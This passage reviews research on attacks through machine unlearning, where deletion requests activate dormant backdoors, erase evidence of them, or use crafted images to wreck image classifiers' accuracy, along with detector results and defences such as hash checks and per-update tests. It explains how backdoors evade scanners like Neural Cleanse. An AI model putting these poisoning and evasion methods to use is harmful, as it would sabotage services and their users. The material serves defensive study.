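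Exact unlearning gives the UBA-Inf attacker the best result, as expected from the definition of unlearning. Sharding doesn't stop the attack, but the attacker needs more images to influence enough of the small models to win the vote. On CIFAR-10, BAU took 400 images in total without sharding and 1,600 with five shards. Sharding also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 81%. Zhang and colleagues call SISA, the sharding method, approximate, although it retrains on the remaining data.

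Approximate methods are less predictable. Huang, Mao and Zhong split the 200 camouflage images into four batches of fifty and unlearned them with GBU, which replaces the images to be deleted with altered ones and adjusts the model's parameters to match. The attack's success rate rose from 22% to 51% after the first batch, then went to 17%, 24% and 77%. When the operator instead unlearned the 200 images together with 4,800 clean ones, the rate ended at 20%, but clean accuracy dropped by almost nine percentage points.

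Continued training on new uploads tends to weaken backdoors, but an operator can't rely on it to remove a dormant one. In the CIFAR-10 runs, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% within about 20 passes over new data after the last poisoned data arrived. UBA-Inf faded in the same way, but deleting the camouflage brought it back, and its success rate then stayed above 50% for about 80 passes.

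### Deletion that removes the evidence

An attacker can also use deletion to switch a backdoor off. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* by Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), the backdoor works from the day of release. After using it, the attacker asks the operator to delete some of the poisoned data, and the trigger then mostly fails in a later audit.

The attacker designs the trigger with a small network, the generator, which computes a slightly different change for every picture. To train it, the attacker poisons an imitation of the operator's model, copies it, and simulates the deletion on the copy. The generator learns mainly to make the poisoned model give triggered pictures the false label and the copy give them the correct one. Further terms in the training loss keep the changes hard to see and prevent them from fooling a model with no backdoor. The two main goals conflict because a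 backdoor that works well is hard to remove. When their gradients point in opposing directions, the attacker removes part of the opposing component from one of them before updating the generator.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data (half of the target class) and later deleted 250 of those images. With a first-order approximate unlearning method, the success rate fell from 98% to 25%. With UnrollSGD (another approximate method) and a trigger trained for it, the rate fell from 97% to 0.1%.

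Much of this drop comes from the unlearning methods themselves. COMBAT, an existing backdoor not designed to be revocable, fell from 99% to 46% and 18% under the same two methods. The deletion is also noticeable, because clean accuracy dropped from 94% to about 90% with the first-order method and 83% with UnrollSGD.

Song and colleagues report no test of full retraining, but retraining would probably preserve the backdoor. Deleting 250 of 2,500 poison images leaves 4.5% of the original training data poisoned, and in their tests a 3% share gave a success rate of 90%. An operator who uses approximate methods needs another way to keep the evidence. The simplest is to test each version of the model while it is in service and keep the results, since a scan of the current version can't show how earlier ones behaved.

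### When researchers ran the detectors

Most published tests run detectors only before deletion. Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on BAU's initial models and got an average anomaly index of 1.06, well below the threshold of 2. A second detector, Randomized Channel Shuffling, did slightly worse than guessing. Neural Cleanse and two other scanners, Pixel-Backdoor and AEVA, also missed UBA-Inf on all four datasets.

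In *ReVeil*, detection depended on how much camouflage the attacker supplied. With the checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10 and equal amounts of poison and camouflage, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Beatrix all found the backdoor. STRIP checks whether a prediction stays suspiciously stable when the image is altered, and Beatrix looks for unusual patterns in the network's internal signals. Neural Cleanse and STRIP missed the backdoor once there was three times as much camouflage as poison, and Beatrix missed it at four times. Limiting how much data an attacker can contribute therefore also makes these scans more useful.

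Filters that look for suspicious training images didn't do much better. Two of the three that Huang, Mao and Zhong tried found only about a tenth of UBA-Inf's poison. The third found about 30% in its best case, on a dataset of traffic signs.

Cleaning the model before the deletion doesn't reliably work either. Fine-tuning (further training) reduced UBA-Inf's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 8%. When the operator then unlearned the camouflage with PUMA, an approximate method that uses influence estimates, the rate rose to 80%, the same as without fine-tuning. I-BAU, a defence that searches for any small change to which the model is too sensitive and trains the sensitivity away, did better against UNCLEAN. It lowered the success rate after deletion on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 59%, but that is still high.

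Huang, Mao and Zhong also scanned CIFAR-10 models after the deletion, which the detector tests for BAU, *ReVeil* and UNCLEAN did not do. After full retraining, Neural Cleanse, Pixel-Backdoor and AEVA all flagged the ordinary patch trigger. After approximate unlearning with PUMA or GBU, only Neural Cleanse flagged it, even though the trigger worked in more than 80% of attempts. An operator who uses approximate unlearning and a single scanner could easily release a model with an active backdoor.

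The attacker can also choose a trigger that the scanners are bad at finding. An attacker optimises the Narcissus trigger so that the model treats it as a typical feature of the target class, and the trigger works with correctly labelled poisoned samples. None of the three scanners flagged a UBA-Inf model with this trigger after deletion, whichever unlearning method the operator used. Fine-tuning after full retraining reduced the patch trigger's success rate from 100% to 10%, but reduced the Narcissus trigger's only from 96% to 90%.

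### Checking the images in a request

Scanning a model after every deletion takes a lot of computation because Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose first checking the images that a user asks to delete. An operator could refuse a suspicious request, or carry it out and scan the updated model.

Their first check measures how unsure the current model is about each image. If the model assigns probability p_c to class c, the score is

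Gini impurity = 1 − Σ p_c²

A model that gives one class a 99% probability scores about 0.02, and one that splits its probability equally between two classes scores 0.5. Models are usually confident about their own training images, but they should be less confident about camouflage images, because the poison images carry the same trigger and pull the model towards a different answer.

The second check works only with sharded training. The operator compares the probabilities that the small models give to the image's correct label. For an ordinary dog photograph, all of them should give "dog" a high probability. A camouflage image may get a high probability for its correct label only from the small model that trained on it, so the operator treats a large spread as suspicious.

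Zhang and colleagues report each check's AUROC, the probability that a random camouflage image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They don't report how many requests the checks would wrongly accept or refuse at a fixed threshold. Before any deletion, the first check scored between 0.77 and 0.92 against the white-square trigger without sharding, and averaged 0.84 over four datasets. With five shards, its average fell to 0.70, while the second check averaged 0.82. The second check also did worse as the number of shards grew, because small models that train on less data disagree more about clean images too.

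Huang, Mao and Zhong tested the first check with its threshold set to refuse 10% of clean images. When the operator then retrained without the images that passed, the researchers' version of BAU had a success rate of 42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% without the check, and UBA-Inf had a success rate of 73%. On the traffic signs, both attacks stayed above 70%.

Refusing a tenth of clean images is a serious drawback of this check. If a service receives deletion requests covering 10,000 genuine photographs and 100 camouflage images, the check wrongly stops 1,000 photographs. Even if it caught every camouflage image, ten of every eleven images it stopped would be genuine.

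With three shards, the second check reduced UBA-Inf's success rate from 100% to 2% on traffic signs and to 23% on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 the rate stayed at 92%. With five shards, the rates on traffic signs and digits were 55% and 60%. Huang, Mao and Zhong don't state how many clean images this check refused, so its successes are hard to judge.

UNCLEAN avoids both checks more simply. The images in the request are ordinary photographs with correct labels and no trigger, so the model's confidence on them should be as high as on anyone else's, and the small models' predictions should agree. A better score for individual images wouldn't help, because an honest person could submit the same photographs. Arazzi and colleagues believe no defence can fully prevent an attack with a clean forget set, but their experiments don't establish that, since they left out retraining and ran no scan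 after the deletion. The operator can still check what else the same account contributed and how the model behaves after the photographs are deleted.

### A test for every updated model

A service can test the updated model with little effort by running it on the deleted images. In BAU, UBA-Inf and *ReVeil*, the camouflage carries the trigger, so once the backdoor is active, the updated model should give many of the deleted images the attacker's label. This prediction follows from how the attacks work and still needs an experiment to confirm it.

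If the operator retrains without the woman's fifty photographs, they are like any others the model has never seen. A classifier that is right 90% of the time will get about five wrong, and the mistakes will usually fall into several classes. If the fifty images are instead an attacker's camouflage, and the trigger works 78% of the time, as in BAU on CIFAR-10, the retrained model will label about 39 of them "dog", although hardly any of them show one. To detect this, the operator only has to count the predicted labels before discarding the images. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, so the test should also work for some triggers that the scanners miss.

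Approximate unlearning complicates the comparison, because over-unlearning can also make the model misclassify photographs that an honest person asked to delete. The operator can take a copy of the old model, unlearn an equally large random set of similar photographs from it, and check how the resulting model classifies them. If the random beach photographs are spread across several classes but nearly all the photographs in the deletion request are classified as "dog", the operator should hold back the update.

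UNCLEAN's deleted photographs carry no trigger, so the operator also has to run the requesting user's remaining uploads through the old and new models. These still include the triggered beach pictures, many of which the new model should now label "dog". Even this test would probably miss the AAAI attack, because all its triggered pictures already belong to the target class. For that attack, the operator has to rely on scanning the updated model, preferably with Neural Cleanse and at least one detector that works differently.

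The operator should repeat these tests after every unlearning step, before the new model goes into service. A good result from the previous step is weak evidence that the new model is safe. In the GBU run, the success rate jumped from 24% to 77% with the last fifty images. It also helps to compare each model with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that passed a full review, because an attacker can spread the deletions over many small requests. A request for a single photograph gives the operator almost nothing to count, so the test works best on all the images deleted in one update together.

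## Checking that the requested data were in the training set

Most of the attacks described so far depend on data that the attacker planted in the training set. A direct attack needs no planted data, because it exploits the lack of a check that the data in a deletion request were used in training. In the formula U(A(D), D, F), the forget set F should be part of the training set D, but many approximate methods compute their update from whatever images the user submits.

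### What an altered item does to a model

Take a classifier with two weights, w = (1, 0). It labels an item x positive if w·x is above zero and negative if it is below. The operator trained it on two items, (0.5, 0) with the label +1 and (−0.5, 0) with the label −1, by multiplying each item by its label and adding the results:

w = (0.5, 0) + (0.5, 0) = (1, 0)

Let the loss on an item be −y(w·x), where y is the label. Its gradient is −yx, so a gradient-ascent step of size 1 subtracts yx from the weights. If the person who contributed the positive item asks the operator to unlearn it, the weights become

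(1, 0) − (0.5, 0) = (0.5, 0)

All predictions stay the same, and these are exactly the weights the operator would get by training on the other item alone. But suppose the contributor changes the item to (1.5, 0) before submitting it. Then the result is

(1, 0) − (1.5, 0) = (−0.5, 0)

and every prediction reverses. Submitting the genuine item three times has the same effect, since the three copies add up to (1.5, 0). The operator therefore has to check both that the item was in the training set and that nobody has already unlearned it.

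Tripling the brightness of a photograph would be easy to spot. However, Huang and colleagues prove that many small changes can do the same work, at least in a linear classifier trained by this adding-up rule. Their attacker adds a small vector of length ε to each item, pointing along the model's own weights:

x′ = x + εy · w/‖w‖

When the operator unlearns m of these items, the additions remove a total length of εm from the weights. For n random training items of length about 1, the weights are only about √n long. Once m exceeds about √n/ε, the weights point the opposite way and the classifier gets every retained item wrong. With ε = 0.5, this takes just over 20 altered items for 100 training items and just over 200 for 10,000, so the attacker needs a smaller share of a larger training set.

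The proof requires far more features than training items, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that it explains their results on neural networks. They suspect that small changes to the pixels can cause much larger changes in a neural network's gradient.

An honest person can also cause damage by asking for the deletion of something the model never learned. To first order, a gradient-ascent step of size η changes the loss on the retain set by

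η ∇L(F) · ∇L(R)

so the harm to other people's data depends on how far the two gradients point the same way. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, measured this in a language model that had memorised facts about invented authors. When they unlearned some of those facts, the average probability of a correct answer about other authors fell from 0.995 to 0.66. When they added an equal number of facts that the model had never seen, it fell to 0.41, although the model forgot the memorised facts only slightly better. The gradients of the unseen facts overlapped far more with those of the retain set. Checking requests therefore also protects a service against honest mistakes.

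### Over-unlearning with only query access

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who sees only the probabilities that the model assigns to each class. The company that hosts the model has a test set but none of the training data. The attacker contributed between 10% and 50% of the training images in one class and alters them before asking for their deletion.

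Hu and colleagues mainly tested a gradient-based method that needs only the submitted images:

w ← w + τ (∇L(F) − ∇L(N))

Here τ is the step size and N is a set of random-noise images that replace F. The first term is ordinary gradient ascent, and the second trains the model to fit the noise.

They call it over-unlearning when unlearning the altered images leaves the model less accurate than unlearning the originals by the same method would. For example, suppose a classifier gets 90% of dogs right, and 88% after the operator unlearns some unaltered dog pictures. If unlearning altered versions of those pictures instead brings it down to 80%, the alterations account for eight of the ten lost points, and the other two come from deleting the data.

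Their simplest attack, blending, faintly mixes another picture into each image the attacker submits. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, they mixed pictures of cats into pictures of airplanes, hoping the model would unlearn cats as well. With 400 images, accuracy on cats fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points more than after an honest request, depending on how visible the cats were. With 2,000 images, it fell by 2.8 to 8.1 points. Blending in birds, horses or ships lowered accuracy on those classes by at most 0.2 points. The attack had no measurable effect on the blended-in class in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, or in STL-10, which has ten classes of larger pictures.

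Hu and colleagues conclude that blending is unreliable, but it lowered overall accuracy in their own results. After 10% of the airplanes in CIFAR-10 were deleted, the model classified 73.2% of all test pictures correctly with blending and 79.3% without. Cats make up only a tenth of the test set, so the loss must have fallen mostly on other classes, probably airplanes. Blending may therefore be an effective way to damage the model overall, even if it doesn't reliably damage a chosen second class.

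The other attack pushes each image towards the model's decision boundary, where a slight change would alter the predicted label. Hu and colleagues reason that such images are more informative to the model. More concretely, if the model assigns probability p to the correct label, the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to that label's score is p − 1. The derivative has size 0.01 for an image with p = 0.99 and 0.5 for an image halfway between two classes, which is fifty times as large. Gradient ascent on images near the boundary can therefore change the model far more than on typical training images.

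The attacker looks for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make the model choose another label. They can't compute gradients on a model they don't control, so they estimate them by changing one pixel value slightly, querying the model again and noting how the probabilities change. The attacker can submit the last version before the predicted label changes or the first one after. The earlier version is safer because its submitted label still matches the model's prediction.

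The table gives the model's overall test accuracy in percent after each kind of request. Before unlearning, accuracy was 79.8% on CIFAR-10, 51.1% on CIFAR-100 and 56.6% on STL-10.

| Data | Images in request | Original images | Pushed up to the boundary | Pushed across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 79.3 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 78.7 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
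| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| STL-10 | 200 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 32.8 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the drop in accuracy was in one class, airplanes. Accuracy on airplanes was about 88% before any request and 82% after an honest request to delete 400 images, but only about 30% after a request to delete 400 pushed images. With 2,000 pushed images, it was about 2%. The attacker can also influence which wrong label the model gives. When Hu and colleagues pushed 2,000 airplanes up to the boundary with "cat", the updated model labelled 378 test airplanes as cats, compared with five after an honest request.

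Results varied with the model and the unlearning method. A ResNet lost only one to three points on CIFAR-10, compared with almost six for the main model. The attack was also weaker when the operator unlearned by giving the submitted images random labels and training on them briefly. With this method, models lost at most about three points more than they did after an honest request. Hu and colleagues think the random labels disrupt the information the attacker added. They also warn that this method may leave traces of the data in the model.

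An operator may be able to detect the attacker from their queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so testing each value once for 400 images would take about 1.2 million queries. An operator who keeps query logs could look for long runs of nearly identical images from an account that later requests a deletion.

### Unlearn and Burn

Hu's attacker moves images to places where they are likely to do harm. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang and colleagues optimise the harm itself. If X stands for the submitted images, the attacker maximises

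g(X) = L(R) after the operator unlearns X

where L(R) is the loss on the retain set. The attacker starts with genuine training images, keeps their labels and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise g.

A white-box attacker can calculate the best adjustment. If the operator makes a single gradient-ascent update from w to w′, then

∇g(X) = η [∇x ∇w ℓ(X, w)]ᵀ ∇L(R, w′)

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that raises the retain loss fastest. The factor in brackets converts that direction into changes to the pixels. UBA-Inf uses the same mixed derivative to design its camouflage. On one data-centre graphics processor, a thousand adjustments took about 70 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 13 to 30 minutes for ImageNet.

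Huang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet, using requests to delete 10 to 100 images. Test accuracy fell as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, so the updated model did worse than chance, like the toy classifier with reversed weights. Honest requests of the same sizes left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 87% to 88%.

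The table shows how many percentage points of retain-set accuracy the model lost compared with an honest request. Each cell gives the average over five randomly chosen sets of images, followed by the largest loss. In the "transferred" column, the attacker made the images using a different model.

| Images in request | CIFAR-10, white-box | ImageNet, white-box | CIFAR-10, transferred | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, black-box |
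|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 / 94 | 32 / 71 | 48 / 68 | 39 / 42 | 69 / 80 |
| 20 | 93 / 95 | 80 / 96 | 29 / 37 | 27 / 35 | 60 / 93 |
| 50 | 92 / 94 | 95 / 97 | 12 / 14 | 16 / 20 | 56 / 95 |
| 100 | 92 / 95 | 97 / 97 | 4 / 4 | 12 / 15 | 26 / 56 |

The researchers tried a range of attack settings and kept the most damaging result, so these figures apply to an attacker who can tune the request before sending it.

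The black-box attacker can't calculate the gradient. They add random noise Δ to the images, subtract the same noise from another copy, and compare the retain loss after a trial deletion of each:

∇g(X) ≈ ½ [g(X + Δ) − g(X − Δ)] Δ

A thousand steps need at least two thousand trial deletions, each followed by a report of the loss on the retain set.

The published black-box results are also inconsistent. Huang and colleagues write that on CIFAR-10, retain accuracy fell by up to 89.6 points and test accuracy fell to 8.5%. But their detailed results show that accuracy fell by at most 42 points on the retain set and 38 on the test set, which would leave test accuracy near 50%. For ImageNet, they report that retain accuracy fell by up to 80.3 points and test accuracy fell to as low as 1.3%. But the 80.3-point figure matches only the results for requests with ten images. With 50 images, the largest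 loss in retain accuracy was 94.6 points.

Transferring an attack between models is more realistic because it requires no trial deletions on the operator's system. Huang and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, used it to make the altered images, and submitted them as deletion requests to a ResNet-18 that someone else had trained with unknown settings. Ten images lowered the second model's accuracy by 48 percentage points on average, but a hundred lowered it by less than four. Both models had the same architecture and public training data, so the attack would probably do less damage to a model trained on private photographs.

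An attacker who has no training images can create a deletion request from random pixels or images from another dataset. Requests to delete ten images that began as random pixels lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by up to 67 points in the black-box setting, and requests to delete ten that began as CIFAR-100 images lowered it by up to 31. An operator who compared such a request with the training data would probably notice that none of the images matched.

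These experiments cover only image classifiers and three forms of gradient ascent. Two of the forms also use the retain set to protect the model's accuracy, but this didn't help much, as the largest accuracy losses were between 89 and 97 points. A request designed for one form worked about as well on the others. Influence-function updates also use the gradient of the submitted images, so they may have the same weakness, but Huang and colleagues didn't test them. Crafted text requests to language models need separate treatment.

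The attack might also be weaker against a busy service. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) point out in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* that a large operator would process malicious requests along with honest ones, which could either strengthen the attack or weaken it. Huang and colleagues used a gradient-ascent method that averages over the forget set, so ten altered images in a batch of 128 would make up only 8% of the average.

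### Attacks that a test set would catch

An operator who tests each update would not release a model with 3.6% accuracy, so the attack would waste one update and delay requests from honest users in the same batch. The attack is much more dangerous to a service that releases updates automatically.

Other versions are harder to notice. Huang and colleagues could damage accuracy on one chosen CIFAR-10 class while lowering it on the other classes by less than ten points. Hu's pushed airplane images lowered overall accuracy by only about six points, which an operator might accept as a side effect of deletion. Testing each class separately would reveal both attacks.

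Even that isn't enough against the attack described in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025), which uses crafted requests to damage a model's estimates of its own uncertainty without changing its predicted labels. A photograph service that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would then send the wrong ones, even though its accuracy looked normal. The operator can compare the model's confidence with how often it is right, before and after each update, but it is safer to stop altered images before they reach the unlearning method.

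### Comparing a request with stored data

The strictest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The operator stores a hash of every training image and refuses any submitted image whose hash isn't on the list. This stops every altered image described above. Jasiorski and colleagues still consider attacks with non-training items practical against services that lack such a safeguard.

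Hashes take up little space. Ten million three-megabyte photographs fill 30 terabytes, while their 32-byte hashes fill 320 megabytes. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes an earlier system in which the company keeps the hashes of its current training items on one list and moves each hash to a second list when it unlearns the item. The second list helps the company prove to users that it has removed their data. An operator could also use the two lists to refuse requests to delete items that are unknown or already unlearned.

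In surveys such as *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), "verification" means checking whether the operator unlearned the data. An operator can pass this check and still accept requests for images that were never in the training set, so auditors should be careful with the term.

Hu and colleagues raise two objections to hashing. One is that it weakens privacy, because a host that holds the hashes can check whether any photograph was in the training set. The company that trained the model can reduce this risk by keeping the hashes itself and answering the host's questions, but the host still learns whether each photograph it asks about was in the set.

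Exact hash matching also rejects copies submitted in good faith. The woman who wants her fifty photographs removed may have only the versions that a messaging app compressed. They look the same to her, but none of their hashes match. The operator can avoid some of these failures by hashing the pixel values instead of the file, so that converting between lossless formats doesn't matter. This doesn't help with JPEG, which loses data even at its highest quality setting. Hu and colleagues warn that a service that wrongly refuses valid requests could face fines under the GDPR.

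Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records which squares are brighter than average. Similar pictures get similar hashes, and the operator accepts a request if the number of differing bits is below a threshold. Huang and colleagues tested four perceptual hashes and LPIPS, which compares the features a trained neural network extracts from two images. They used JPEG copies of a hundred CIFAR-10 images as honest requests and altered versions of the images as malicious ones.

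When the attacker could change the pixels without limit, most of these checks had an AUROC above 0.7, and LPIPS did very well. The researchers then made the attacker keep each image within a fixed pixel distance of the original. This weakened the attack only slightly, but the AUROC often fell well below 0.5, and LPIPS became the worst of the five. The altered images were now closer to the stored originals than the honest JPEG copies were, so any threshold loose enough to accept the honest copies also accepts the attacker's. Reversing the rule to reject the closer images wouldn't help either, since an attacker can easily add more distortion.

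An operator that stores the full training images can measure the pixel distance directly. This check also failed, unsurprisingly, since the attacker was keeping that distance small.

Hu and colleagues also consider using membership inference to check requests, but describe it as resource-intensive, inaccurate and especially weak on models that generalise well. It would probably also classify a slightly altered training image as a member of the training set.

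### Using the stored item instead of the submitted one

Whatever difference a tolerant check allows for the sake of honest copies, an attacker can use for harmful changes. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues suggest that the operator use the submitted image only to search the training data, then unlearn the closest stored image. The woman's compressed photograph leads to her original upload, and an attacker's altered photograph leads to the unaltered one, so the attacker's pixels never enter the update.

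The operator should also take the label from the stored record, because in Hu's setting the requesting user may supply the label. Users with accounts could select their uploads from a list, so the operator wouldn't need an image search. An image search is still useful for someone who finds that another person uploaded a photograph of them.

The closest image may belong to someone else. Tourists take nearly identical photographs of famous buildings, and an attacker could submit a picture that matches another person's upload. The operator therefore has to confirm that the user has the right to remove the stored item. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) studies a server that doesn't check this, where messages come from, or whether they repeat. A malicious participant can use such a server to learn about data that someone else has deleted. Ownership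 checks stop invented records and unauthorised repeats, but the attacker can still learn something by adding valid data and watching how the model changes.

The protocol also requires the operator to keep the training images. This takes storage space, and anyone who breaks in gets the photographs instead of a list of hashes. Hu and colleagues assume that many hosts keep no training data for legal and privacy reasons. Such a host could forward each request to the company that trained the model, which would find the stored item and either send it to the host for the update or carry out the unlearning itself.

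*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) lists several unlearning methods that can work without direct access to the forget set (the deleted images), including Fisher Forgetting and further training on the retain set. These methods also keep the attacker's pixels out of the update. The operator must still check the request to know which records to leave out of the retain set. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, where the user supplies only a name and the operator works out what to unlearn.

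A service with its own upload records should identify the item by its record or an exact hash, and use the image search only if that fails. In either case, the operator should unlearn the stored version and mark it as deleted.

### Choosing harmful combinations of genuine items

Even with a perfect check, users can still choose which training items to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten unaltered CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each set with gradient ascent. Unlearning a normal set left the model with an error of 3.8% on the retain set, but unlearning the worst set left it with an error of 30.9%.

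The researchers only sampled forget sets at random, so a deliberate search might find more damaging ones. But the researchers could draw from the whole training set and see the result of every trial, while a real attacker can normally delete only their own uploads. An attacker with fifty photographs can still choose from about ten billion different sets of ten, but needs a way to test them, such as an imitation model. The operator can reduce the risk by combining small requests, since small forget sets caused the most damage, and by testing the updated model before release.

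Retraining is much less sensitive to the choice of data to delete. In a similar experiment with exact unlearning and 500 random sets of each size, Huang and colleagues found only a slight vulnerability, which grew with the size of the set. Jasiorski and colleagues removed up to 30% of the training images at random from three datasets and found almost no loss of accuracy after full retraining. With SISA and three shards, accuracy fell steadily as they removed more images.

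Jasiorski and colleagues propose repairing such damage by holding some data in reserve. After unlearning an item, the operator trains the model on the most similar item in the reserve. This restores part of what the deletion removed, including some properties of the deleted item, which the researchers acknowledge is paradoxical. The method also requires a supply of similar items whose owners haven't asked for their deletion.

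An attacker who planted data earlier can use a genuine deletion request to do more than lower the model's accuracy. In the UNCLEAN attack by Arazzi and colleagues, the request contains only unaltered training photographs, so it would pass every check that compares submitted images with stored ones.

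## Judging requests for genuine data

A deletion request can damage the model even when it passes every check against the training set because the photographs belong to the user and exactly match the stored copies. The user may choose ordinary photographs whose deletion does unusual harm, or may have contributed very useful photographs in order to withdraw them later. The user may also have altered photographs before training so that deleting them has a planned effect, as in the camouflage attacks.

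Deletion can also do harm when nobody intends any. Suppose one photographer supplied nearly all of the site's pictures of beaches at night. Once she withdraws them, the model will be worse at recognising such beaches, even if the operator retrains it perfectly. Full retraining therefore gives the right comparison. If acc(M) is the test accuracy of a model M, and M′ is the updated model, the total drop is

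acc(A(D)) − acc(M′) = [acc(A(D)) − acc(A(R))] + [acc(A(R)) − acc(M′)]

The first bracket is the ordinary loss from having less data. The second is damage that the unlearning method added.

Ordinary data deletion can affect more than accuracy. *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* reports that randomly removing 2% to 10% of the training images weakened models' resistance to deliberately altered images. In *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) unlearned the records of randomly chosen people from one racial group in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and the model became less fair. An attacker can aim for the same result, and *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining* (2024) designs deletion requests that make models trained on student data less fair.

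### Useful images contributed in order to withdraw them

In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues designed the unlearning usability attack to work against a service that checks every request against a list of hashes. The attacker uploads helpful images, waits for the company to train on them, and then requests the deletion of exactly the same images. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of the unlearning method.

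The attacker makes the images by dataset condensation, which compresses many pictures into a few synthetic ones. Take n real pictures xᵢ of one class and m synthetic pictures sⱼ. A network φ with random parameters θ turns each picture into a list of features, and the attacker adjusts the synthetic pixels to minimise

E_θ ‖ (1/n) Σ φ_θ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ_θ(sⱼ) ‖²

The synthetic pictures then have nearly the same average features as the real ones, whichever random network computes the features. Each synthetic picture holds a lot of information. A network trained on one per class classified 28% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 13% for a network trained on one real picture per class.

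Ma and colleagues tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker who colludes with the model's developer sees all the training data. One who colludes with other users sees between 1% and 10% of it. An attacker with no accomplices sees none of it and instead condenses a similar public dataset, such as plain handwritten digits (MNIST) when the target model was trained on digits over photographic backgrounds (MNIST-M).

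The table gives test accuracy in percent. The last two columns compare unlearning ordinary images with unlearning the same number of the attacker's images.

| Data | Training data the attacker saw | Share withdrawn | Before deletion | Trained without the attacker's images | Gradient ascent: ordinary / attacker's | Amnesiac Unlearning: ordinary / attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 0.2% | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.4 / 69.8 | 86.0 / 10.3 |
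| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 0.2% | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.3 / 77.8 | 86.9 / 10.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 0.2% | 64.4 | 64.1 | 63.4 / 41.8 | 47.4 / 3.2 |
| MNIST | All | 0.17% | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.1 / 76.1 | 99.0 / 44.3 |
| MNIST-M | None | 0.33% | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 / 74.9 | 94.1 / 82.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, some classes | None | 1% | 77.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 / 68.3 | 69.7 / 47.7 |

An attacker who saw 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures could mount a serious attack. The Tiny-ImageNet row is weaker evidence. Its accuracies are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 300 pictures. The six-point gap under gradient ascent would then be a difference of about 18 pictures.

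A control experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that gradient ascent causes the damage in the first row, although they attribute the damage to the amount of information removed with the attacker's images. A CIFAR-10 model trained without those images was 89.7% accurate, about the same as the model trained with them. Leaving the images out therefore had roughly no effect on accuracy, while gradient ascent lowered it by about 20 points. The synthetic images condense information that is still available in the 50,000 real pictures, so a retrained model can learn it again.

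The operator in these experiments chose the unlearning settings on ordinary images, then applied them unchanged to images that had a much larger effect on the parameters. The operator also couldn't repair the model by training it further on other people's data. Ma and colleagues claim only that the attack works against approximate methods, and their control suggests that full retraining would stop it.

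Four poison detectors that examine the data or the trained model's features found none of the attacker's CIFAR-10 images, although they found between 57.5% and 100% of the samples from three ordinary backdoor attacks. A fifth, which trains a model partly on random labels to expose poison, also found none. Such detectors look for images that stand apart from their class or contain a trigger, but the attacker's condensed images have correct labels, lie close to the centre of their class and help the model learn. A human reviewer might notice that they aren't photographs, but the experiments didn't test this.

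Ma and colleagues suggest an alarm for items that are unusually hard to unlearn, since their images needed larger changes than ordinary ones before the model treated them as unseen. They didn't measure how often honest users would set off the alarm. They also suggest testing accuracy after each deletion, which would easily catch most of the drops in the table.

### Ordinary images selected for their effect

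Huang and colleagues found by random sampling that some sets of ten genuine images do far more damage than others. Zhao and colleagues search for harmful sets deliberately. In their main attack, the attacker chooses which of the available training items to delete so that the model mislabels a particular test item, without adding or altering any training data.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all. The attacker instead gives each item p a number ω_p between 0 and 1 and multiplies its effect on the update by

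1 / (1 + exp(−c(2ω_p − 1)))

When the constant c is large, this weight is close to 0 if ω_p is below one half and close to 1 if ω_p is above it. The weight changes smoothly, so the attacker can use gradients to find good values of ω_p, then request the deletion of every item whose ω_p is at least one half.

On CIFAR-10, this produced the chosen wrong label in 74% to 82% of attempts with four approximate methods, compared with 4% to 10% for random deletions. With SISA, the sharded retraining method, it succeeded in 67% of attempts, compared with 13% for random deletions. On a table of health survey answers, the SISA figures were 74% and 47%, so even random deletions often had the effect the attacker wanted.

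The SISA results show that comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can miss a planned attack. SISA produces the retrained model itself, so the harm counts as ordinary loss from deleting data. To measure the effect of choosing those particular examples, the operator has to compare the request with random deletions of the same size from the same classes. The photographer's request to delete night beaches would stand out there too, so this comparison can show that a request is unusually harmful but not why the person made it.

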